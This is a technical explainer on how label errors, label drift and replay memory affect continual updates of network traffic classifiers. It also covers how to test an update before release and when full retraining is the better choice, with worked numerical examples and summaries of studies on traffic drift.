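Correcting labels can raise a classifier's score by improving its training data or by removing errors from the test labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), which is not about traffic, isolates the second effect by scoring the same model against both the original and the corrected test labels. Suppose 30 of 1,000 test flows are botnet traffic mislabelled "benign". Classifier A identifies all 30 as botnet traffic and makes 20 other mistakes, so it scores 95% on the original labels and 98% on the corrected ones. Classifier B classifies the 30 flows as benign and also makes 20 other mistakes, so it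 scores 98% on the original labels and 95% on the corrected ones. An operator who relied on the original labels would choose B, the worse classifier.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* uses a corrected version of the dataset and removes duplicate flows and flows with conflicting labels. This avoids contradictory training examples, but it may make the test easier than classifying real traffic, where flows from different applications can look identical.

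Researchers also redefine the categories. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that studies used different versions of the dataset's 15 categories and that some left categories out. This makes it hard to tell which method is better. Ariffin and colleagues, for example, kept four denial-of-service attacks separate, while *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* groups attacks into families such as "DoS". Mistaking one denial-of-service attack for another counts as an error only when the attacks are separate categories.

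### Splitting a category with 100 exemplars

A replay memory keeps the label that each flow had when the operator stored it. Suppose the memory holds 100 flows labelled "video", 70 recorded and 30 live. The operator then adds a category for live video and keeps "video" for recordings. An expert labels some new live flows, but nobody corrects the memory, so the update trains the classifier on new live flows with the new label and 30 old ones still labelled "video".

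Suppose also that all live flows have the same features and differ clearly from recordings. The loss is then lowest when the classifier's probabilities for a live flow match the proportions of the two labels.

| New flows labelled "live" | Stored live flows labelled "video" | Probability of "live" for a live flow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 100 | 30 | 77% |
| 300 | 30 | 91% |

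With ten new flows, the classifier would still label all live video as "video", the category the operator had split. With 100, it would choose the right label, but at 77% confidence. A detector with Cui and colleagues' threshold of 0.975 would therefore still send live flows to the expert as unknown. Correcting the 30 old labels would raise the probability of the right label to 100% in every row.

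The operator does not know which exemplars are live, so an expert has to examine all 100, which would take less than two hours at one minute each. If the stored records lack the detail to tell live from recorded video, the operator could discard the exemplars, but then nothing would protect the classifier from forgetting recorded video during the update.

A better option is to give the classifier separate outputs for recorded and live video and train the old exemplars on the two combined:

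loss = −ln(p_recorded + p_live)

If the classifier gives an exemplar a 50% probability of being recorded video, 30% of being live video and 20% of being chat, the combined probability of video is 80%. Training raises this total and lowers the probability of chat. The exemplars can therefore still help separate video from other traffic, while the expert's new labels train the classifier to distinguish live video from recorded video.

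Merging labels is simpler. The operator gives both sets of exemplars the same new label, and can also merge the two outputs without training by adding their probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives a flow a 30% probability for each of two password-guessing attacks and 40% for benign traffic. Merging the two attacks changes the flow's label from benign to password guessing, which now has a probability of 60%.

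### Old labels in distillation and testing

Distillation can preserve an old label even when the memory is correct, because its training targets come from the previous classifier. Suppose an expert changes a flow's label from "browsing" to "botnet", and the classifier already has both categories. The old classifier gives the flow a 95% probability of browsing and 5% of botnet. If the update uses Learning without Forgetting with a temperature of 1, and other terms are negligible, the loss on this flow is lowest when the probability of botnet is

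(1 + 0.05 × λ) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the new label's probability is 52.5%, barely enough to change the label. With λ = 2, it is 37%, and the old label stays. The operator can avoid this conflict by leaving relabelled flows out of the distillation loss. Splitting a category by adding a new output causes less conflict, because the old classifier had no score for live video for distillation to preserve.

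Systems that classify a flow by searching a database, such as MalRAG, are easier to correct because a new label takes effect at the next search, without any training. Full retraining does not solve the problem if the archive still contains the old labels.

Outdated test labels can make a good update look like catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a test set has 100 flows labelled "video", 30 of them live, and the classifier labels 95 correctly. Live video then becomes its own category, and the updated classifier labels all 100 flows correctly under the new definitions. If the test set keeps the old labels, the 30 live flows count as errors, and accuracy appears to fall from 95% to 70%.

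### When every stored label is wrong

In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin and colleagues tested what happens if someone corrupts the replay memory by replacing every stored label with a wrong one, chosen at random from the other categories in the memory. Accuracy after the last update fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053. The result was almost the same whether the memory held 1%, 5% or 10% of the old traffic.

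The corrupted model probably learned the new attacks fairly well and labelled old traffic as the wrong old categories, as the corrupted memory had trained it to do. Ariffin and colleagues write that it labels almost everything as a single category, but its macro-F1 of 0.2074 suggests otherwise. A model that recognised only the last two of the eight categories, both perfectly, would have an accuracy of 0.0052 and a macro-F1 of 0.25.

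Ordinary label drift is unlikely to do this much damage, because the memory in this experiment contained no correct labels. If 5% of a category's labels are wrong at random, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so the classifier's most probable answer should usually stay the same. But errors concentrated in one kind of traffic can still make the classifier unreliable for that traffic, even when the overall error rate is low. In the video example, only 30 of the 100 old labels were out of date, but they included every stored label for live video.

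Results from Android apps and malware suggest that the location of label errors can matter as much as their number, although these results do not involve a replay memory. In Huang and Yang's experiment with recordings of Android apps, changing fewer than 5% of the labels, a realistic error rate, sharply lowered balanced accuracy because the changes removed every label for almost half of the apps. For malware, Haque and colleagues cite research in which errors that depended on an item's features substantially reduced accuracy even at low rates. They expect such errors to be most common among ambiguous items.

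Overall accuracy may not reveal the damage. In a second test, Ariffin and colleagues altered some stored examples to teach the classifier to treat attacks with a hidden pattern as benign. Accuracy stayed above 0.97, but by six of their nine estimates, the classifier let through at least 95% of these attacks. The other three estimates exceeded 100% because the calculation failed.

### Keeping stored labels up to date

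As a precaution, the operator can number each version of the category definitions, record which version each label follows, and write rules that convert old labels to the new version. How much of the conversion the operator can automate depends on how the definitions changed.

| Change | Can a rule convert the old labels? |
|---|---|
| Renaming a category | Yes |
| Merging categories | Yes |
| Splitting a category | Only if the stored records contain a detail that separates the parts |
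| Moving a threshold | Only if the stored records contain the measurement |
| Revising a verdict | Only for flows that share the new evidence, such as a server address |

The evidence supports keeping the information behind a label more than it supports version numbers. Haque and colleagues could measure the effect of a higher malware threshold because they had each app's number of detections. Kamol and colleagues published their detection counts so that other researchers can choose their own thresholds. Rosay and colleagues could rebuild the flows in CICIDS2017 because its creators had released the raw packets. For a port scan, the equivalent would be to store the number of ports reached along with the label.

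The most direct remedy is to recheck the replay memory. Ariffin and colleagues recommend doing this periodically and say the effort is small compared with the harm a corrupted memory can cause, although their experiments measure the harm and don't test rechecking. The effort depends heavily on the memory's size. At one minute per flow, an expert could check 1,000 exemplars in about 17 hours, but the 68,000 flows in their largest memory would take 142 eight-hour days.

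Storing the date of each label can make partial checks much more effective. In LAMDA, someone who rechecked 100 random malware labels from each year would have had a 99.5% chance of finding at least one reversal among those from 2017, 96% for 2018 and only 5% for 2013. They could then have rechecked all the labels from 2017 and 2018, of which 3.9% had changed, instead of the whole collection, of which 0.8% had. This calculation uses hindsight about one malware dataset, so dates could help less with traffic labels. Recording who assigned each label would allow the same kind of search if one expert's criteria had changed.

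To detect such a change, an operator can take flows that an expert has already labelled and hide them among the new ones. Scattered disagreements with the earlier labels suggest that the expert has become less reliable, while repeated disagreements of the same kind suggest that the expert's criteria have changed. Li and colleagues describe a related practice in which annotators label items with known answers. The nine annotators that Mou and colleagues identified had passed a few easy checks, so such checks are not enough. A serious decline can go unnoticed even with 20 hidden flows, because an expert whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 85% still has an 18% chance of making at most one mistake on them.

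Before one expert replaces another, both should label some of the same flows. Cohen's kappa can measure how well they agree, but it cannot show which of them has changed. A third expert would allow the use of the calculation by Mazzetto and colleagues, which has support from tests on images and video. The shared flows should include difficult cases, such as the resent packets in a port scan, because two experts can agree on every ordinary flow and still apply different rules to the difficult ones.

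## How should an update be tested, and when is full retraining better?

Before releasing an update, an operator should run the old and new models on the same set of stored old flows and newly labelled current flows, and check each category separately. Full retraining is usually better if the operator still has suitable old traffic and enough computing time. Incremental updates make more sense when a new category is needed urgently or the old traffic is no longer available.

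### Finding out why an old category declined

Suppose a classifier seems worse at recognising video after an update that added a game. The operator has a frozen test set of 1,000 old video flows, and an expert labels 1,000 current flows from the same applications. The table gives the share of flows that each model labels correctly.

| Model | Frozen flows | Fresh flows |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.92 | 0.84 |
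| After the update | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The expert also relabels 500 randomly chosen frozen flows without seeing their old labels. Twenty of them, or 4%, get a different label.

The old model scored 8 points lower on fresh flows than on frozen ones. Forgetting cannot explain this gap, because the same model produced both scores. The most likely cause is traffic drift, but label drift may contribute. If the fresh labels follow a new definition that affects 4% of flows, that change could account for up to 4 of the 8 points.

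The score on the frozen flows fell by 7 points after the update. Neither the flows nor their labels changed between the two tests, so the update must have caused the drop. Forgetting is the most likely explanation, though a comparison with the joint model can show whether the longer list of categories contributed.

Adding one category should rarely lower accuracy much. In *When Handshakes Go Dark*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on different numbers of services. Going from 10 to 175 services lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on one dataset, and going from 10 to 102 lowered it by 12.2 points on another.

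If the update also taught the model a new definition of video, outdated frozen labels could explain up to 4 of the 7 lost points. The simplest check is to compare the two models on only the 480 flows whose labels the expert confirmed. If the loss on those flows is still about 7 points, label drift is not the cause.

The 6-point loss on fresh flows shows that the update also made the model worse at classifying current traffic. If that score had stayed at 0.84, the model would have lost mainly its ability to recognise older kinds of traffic, a loss the operator might accept.

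The share of the fall from 0.92 to 0.78 attributed to drift or to the update depends on which is counted first. Counting drift first gives 8 points for drift and 6 for the update, while counting the update first gives 7 for each.

These comparisons also cannot prove that the applications themselves changed. New monitoring software can alter the recorded features, and so can moving to another site. Pashamokhtari, Okui and colleagues recorded traffic from the same 24 types of connected device in 12 homes for 47 days, and found that it differed between homes as well as over time (*Dynamic Inference from IoT Traffic Flows under Concept Drifts*). The fresh flows should therefore come from the same monitoring points as the frozen ones.

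If the expert examines only fresh flows that the classifier labelled "video", the test will miss every video flow that the classifier labelled as something else. Using device logs or a random sample of all traffic would avoid this.

### How fast traffic changes

In an early study, *Data Drift in DL*, Malekghaini, Akbari and colleagues (2022) examined five captures of encrypted traffic from a large internet provider, each one to two hours long, taken between July 2019 and June 2021. A neural network trained on the first capture sorted that capture's flows into eight types of service with 94.5% accuracy. Its accuracy was 36 to 41 percentage points lower on the four later captures.

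The part of the model that used handshake bytes lost an average of 41 points, compared with 33 for the part that used packet sizes, directions and timing. The researchers suspect the losses were partly due to HTTP/2 replacing SPDY, an older web protocol whose traffic was easier to classify.

Their follow-up, *Deep learning for encrypted traffic classification in the face of data drift* (2023), showed that the losses were uneven. After two years, the handshake model recognised 22% of streaming flows and 16% of download flows. When the researchers trained it to recognise individual applications, it missed every WhatsApp flow in the latest capture.

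Captures of an hour or two can differ for reasons other than age, so longer recordings give better evidence of change over time. *CESNET-TLS-Year22* (Hynek, Luxemburk and colleagues, 2024) covers all of 2022 and contains traffic from 180 web services on the Czech national research network, which has about half a million users. *CESNET-QUICEXT-25* covers QUIC traffic from June 2024 to May 2025.

Two studies from 2026 used the 2022 recording to measure how models' performance declines over time. Guan and colleagues tracked ten services. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026) tracked 102 services. The table compares their results with those from Waterloo. Losses are in macro-F1 for the two 2026 studies and in accuracy for Waterloo.

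| Study | Traffic | Time since training | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterloo, 2023 | TLS, 8 services | 1 month; 2 months; 1 year; 2 years | 7.2; 10.3; 26.1; 43.9 |
| Guan and colleagues | TLS, 10 services | 3 weeks; 16 weeks; 33 weeks; 47 weeks | None; 8.1; 15.5; 20.2 |
| Guan and colleagues | QUIC, 10 services | 1 week; 3 weeks | 4.3; 10.1 |
| Abbasi | TLS, 102 services | 8 weeks; 12 weeks; 20 weeks; 35 weeks | 2.2; 5.4; 15.5; 21.5 |

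The losses Abbasi reports are relative to a score of 0.902 about three and a half weeks after training. Nearly half of the decline came between the 12th and 20th weeks, during the summer. The holidays are unlikely to be the main cause, even though many of the network's users are at universities, because the score did not recover in autumn.

Some of the decline that Guan and colleagues measured may come from the monitoring equipment. In week 10 of 2022, the network's operators updated the software that turns packets into flow records, which changed the recorded packet sequences. Guan and colleagues trained their model on week 2, so its losses from week 18 onwards include any effect of the new software. Abbasi left out the first ten weeks and still found a loss of more than 20 points.

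A single change at a large company can also suddenly reduce a classifier's performance. Hynek and colleagues report that a change in the size of Google's certificates caused a steep drop in performance on the QUIC dataset that Guan and colleagues used. This may explain much of the 10-point loss in three weeks.

Retraining can recover much of the performance lost to drift. In *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a decision-tree model on the first week of the 2022 recording. They left one unchanged and retrained the other whenever a detector flagged a change in the traffic. Over the year, the unchanged copy had a mean F1 of 0.55, while the other was retrained 33 times and averaged 0.86.

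The unchanged copy also predates the software update, so the 31-point difference overstates how much retraining helps against natural drift. The drift was also uneven across services, and 83 of the 159 changed at least once. When Soukup and colleagues removed the 28 least stable services, the retrained model's mean F1 rose to 0.91.

These results are a reason to test a classifier only on traffic recorded after its training data. A random split puts flows from the same period in both the training and test sets, which hides drift. Liu and colleagues split a dataset at 6 May 2021 and tested three large pretrained models on the later traffic. They kept only 89 of its 120 applications, partly because some had too few flows before or after that date. An operator who excludes categories for this reason should test them separately, since recently added categories are likely to be among them.

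### Tests before release

The first release test is a minimum score for every category. In the earlier botnet example, a minimum of 85% would have blocked the update that lowered the botnet's score from 92% to 40%. The operator also needs a limit on false alarms, because a model could pass the first test by labelling far too many flows as the botnet.

The second test counts newly introduced errors, meaning flows that the old model labelled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old model is right on 9,500 of 10,000 test flows and the new one on 9,550. The new model might have corrected 50 errors and introduced none, or corrected 350 and introduced 300. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but the 300 new errors would disrupt traffic that the network used to handle correctly.

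The operator should also check which traffic the new errors affect. If 200 of the 300 affect one payroll application, the update could cut off a service that people depend on, even though most categories improved.

The updated model should next run alongside the old one. Both label live traffic, but only the old model's labels control the firewall. Experts can concentrate on flows where the two models disagree. If the models agree on 97% of a million flows, 30,000 disagreements remain, and a random sample of a few hundred of these is enough to estimate which model is right more often. Experts should also check some flows where the models agree, because both can make the same mistake.

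Finally, to be able to reverse the update, the operator needs to keep the old model along with its feature scaling and category definitions. Firewall rules also need a fallback. A rule that blocks the new category "botnet 2" stops working if the operator restores a model without that category.

Full retraining needs the same tests. When Malekghaini and colleagues retrained their network on the capture from April 2021, its accuracy was 40%. The part that used packet sequences had failed to learn, and its accuracy was 11%. Smaller training steps and a layer that ignored empty entries raised that part's accuracy to 88.3%.

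### How many test flows are enough?

A small test set can make a good update look bad, or the reverse. If a model recognises a share r of n independent test flows, the approximate 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √[r × (1 − r) / n]

For a recall of 0.90 on 50 flows, the margin is 0.083. The true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 98%.

| Test flows | Margin at a recall of 0.90 |
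|---|---|
| 50 | 8.3 points |
| 200 | 4.2 points |
| 400 | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many flows, which may be impossible for a rare attack.

Requiring a minimum score for every category also produces false failures. Suppose a classifier has 200 categories, each with a true recall of 90% and 50 test flows. If the minimum is 85%, each category has about a 12% chance of scoring below it, so around 24 would fail by chance. It makes sense to label more flows from a failing category before rejecting the update.

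The margin is larger when the test flows resemble one another. If 50 botnet flows come from five infected machines, a model may get all ten flows from one machine right or all ten wrong. With m flows per machine and a correlation of ρ between their results, the number of independent flows is effectively

n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With a correlation of 0.5, the 50 flows give about as much information as nine independent ones, and the margin grows to roughly 20 points. Abbasi accounted for this effect by resampling whole groups of flows from the same service and day when estimating uncertainty. An operator can reduce the effect by collecting test flows from more machines and more days.

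Comparing two models on the same flows is more precise than comparing two separate scores, because only the flows that exactly one model gets right affect the result. Suppose the old model recognises 45 of 50 botnet flows, and the new one misses three of those 45 and corrects none of the old model's five errors. If new errors and corrections were equally likely, all three changes would be errors one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of harm. Eight new errors and no corrections would happen by chance one time in 256. Both calculations assume that the flows are independent.

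### Deciding when an update is due

A newly discovered category is an obvious reason to update the classifier, but the operator also needs to notice when old categories have drifted. The simplest way is to test the classifier regularly on newly labelled traffic. Because experts' time is limited, several systems try to detect the need for an update with fewer labels or none.

Soukup and colleagues used a detector that Jančička, Soukup and colleagues (2024), in *MFWDD*, had described a year earlier. It compares the current distribution of each feature with the distribution in the training data, then gives more weight to the features that the classifier relies on most:

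drift = w_1 × s_1 + w_2 × s_2 + … + w_n × s_n

Here s_i measures how far feature i has moved, and w_i is its importance to the classifier. The weights add up to one. If drift exceeds a threshold, the system replaces the oldest training flows with current ones and trains a new model.

Suppose three features have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and have moved by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30. The weighted drift is 0.041, while the plain average is 0.11. With a threshold of 0.05, only the plain average would trigger retraining, because the feature that moved the most has little effect on the classifier and so adds little to the weighted drift.

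In the 2025 benchmark, weighting made almost no difference to accuracy. The weighted detector triggered 33 retrainings and gave a mean F1 of 0.857, while the unweighted one triggered 28 and gave 0.856. Soukup and colleagues compared both with no retraining, but not with the same number of retrainings at regular intervals. Their results therefore show that retraining helps, but not that retraining when the detector triggers it works better than retraining on a fixed schedule.

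Jančička and colleagues object to fixed retraining schedules because many retrainings would be unnecessary and expensive. They also warn that frequent retraining could make a model depend on unstable features, and that a fixed schedule doesn't account for recurring patterns such as weekends. These concerns are reasonable, but a drift detector can trigger retraining too late. In the benchmark, the retrained model's F1 fell between May and July without triggering another retraining.

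A detector that examines only features will also miss label drift. It may miss traffic drift in a rare category, because a category that makes up 0.1% of flows barely affects the overall distributions.

Expert labels can reveal both problems. In *Managing Concept Drift in Online Intrusion Detection Systems with Active Learning*, Camarda, De Paola and colleagues (2025) describe a random forest that selects the flows it classifies with the least confidence from each batch for an expert to label. If its accuracy on these flows falls below a threshold, the system keeps the most accurate trees, just under half of the total, and trains replacements for the rest on a mix of old and new flows. The threshold has to allow for these flows being unusually difficult to classify. The system can still miss a new attack that the forest confidently labels as benign, so the expert should also label some randomly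 chosen flows.

Zhang and colleagues added a check of this general kind to their automatic update system in *Sustaining the High Performance of AI-Based Network Traffic Classification Models* (2022). The system first runs an "instability check" to determine whether the classifier needs an update. It then combines instability with prediction confidence into a measure called familiarity, which it uses to pick out unknown traffic. This filter correctly found about seven times more unknown packets than the alternative tested in one scenario, and about three times more in another. These results support the filter, but they provide little evidence about whether the check chooses the right moment to update.

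A sensible arrangement is to run a feature detector continuously and test the classifier every month on a small, newly labelled random sample. The detector can catch sudden changes between tests, and the tests can catch gradual decline and label drift.

### What full retraining costs

Computing time is often a smaller obstacle to full retraining than it seems. Bovenzi and colleagues fully retrained their model in 23 minutes, about ten times as long as an update took. With a large pretrained model, an operator can avoid some of the computation by keeping the pretrained layers fixed and training everything above them from scratch on all categories. Guan and colleagues' system does this, but the fixed layers cannot adapt to new traffic.

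Labelling can cost far more. Full retraining needs no new labels for old categories if the stored flows still represent them and their labels are still correct. If those categories have drifted, the operator needs fresh labelled examples for either full retraining or an incremental update, so this cost comes more from the drift than from the choice of method.

Guan and colleagues found that accuracy rose sharply on three datasets as they increased the training data from 10 to 100 flows per category. Beyond that, it levelled off on one dataset and kept improving up to 500 flows on the other two. At one minute per label, an expert would need about 33 eight-hour days to label 100 new flows for each of 159 services. Soukup and colleagues could retrain 33 times because server names supplied their labels automatically. An operator without server names or device logs could not label flows fast enough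 to retrain that often.

Storage or privacy rules may limit how much old traffic the operator can keep. If each retraining then replaces the oldest flows with the newest, an attack that last appeared eight months ago may drop out of the training data completely. The new model would then fail to recognise it, even though it was trained from scratch. Reserving space for every category prevents this.

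The delay before release includes labelling, training and testing. If an expert needs two days to label a new attack and the trial alongside the old model takes a week, saving 21 minutes of training makes no practical difference. A quick update is more useful when full retraining takes three days and the attack is already spreading.

### Retraining on a stored sample

An operator can keep a balanced sample of each category and train a fresh model on that sample plus the new traffic, instead of using a complex incremental method or retraining on every old flow.

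Research on images suggests that this is hard to beat. In 2020, Ameya Prabhu, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania tested a deliberately simple method called GDumb, which stores a balanced sample of the data as it arrives, then trains a new network from scratch on that sample alone. It did better than many specialised continual-learning methods, often by a wide margin.

In 2023, Prabhu and colleagues compared methods that had access to all the old data but limited computing power. A simple method that continued training on random samples of old and new data did better than the specialised methods. This result favours simple replay over elaborate updates, but it is not evidence for training from scratch, because the simple method started from the existing weights.

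Results on traffic also show that a balanced sample can be enough. When Guan and colleagues trained on all available flows instead of 500 per category, accuracy fell by 5.5 points on a dataset of attacks on connected devices, which they attribute to imbalance. Accuracy barely changed on a TLS dataset and rose by 5 points on a QUIC one. Their test sets had equal numbers of flows from each category, which favours balanced training, so training on all the flows might work better for a network's natural mix.

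An operator can make the same comparison before adopting an incremental method by training a model from scratch on the replay memory and the new flows. Both approaches should get the same computing time and be tested on the same frozen and fresh sets. If the incremental method does no better, the operator has little reason to accept its extra complexity.

### Choosing between an update and full retraining

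The table gives the choice that the evidence and costs favour in common situations.

| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Full retraining fits easily into the time needed for labelling and testing | Full retraining |
| Many old categories have drifted | Full retraining with fresh examples |
| Experts have corrected many labels or redefined categories | Full retraining on the corrected labels |
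| An urgent attack needs a category before full retraining could finish | Incremental update with replay |
| The model is too large to retrain for each new category | Incremental update with replay, or new upper layers on a fixed backbone |
| The operator cannot keep or collect any old traffic | Incremental update without replay, if it passes the release tests |

In the last situation, rejecting the update may be right. Methods that store no old traffic have often lost so much accuracy that the old model would be more useful, perhaps with a separate detector for the new category.

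Many operators could make small updates as categories appear and retrain fully at intervals. If an update takes a tenth as much computation as full retraining, handling five additions with four updates and then one full retraining takes as much as 1.4 full retrainings, instead of 5. Periodic retraining also limits how far losses can build up, which is why Bovenzi and colleagues recommend it after a few updates.

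The interval between full retrainings should depend on test results as well as the number of updates. A category falling below its minimum, or a growing gap from the last joint model on the frozen set, is a reason to retrain early. Between retrainings, the operator could start each update from the last fully retrained model and add all the categories found since then, instead of building on the previous update. Bovenzi and colleagues found that one large update worked better than several small ones, which supports this approach, though they did not test it as a schedule.
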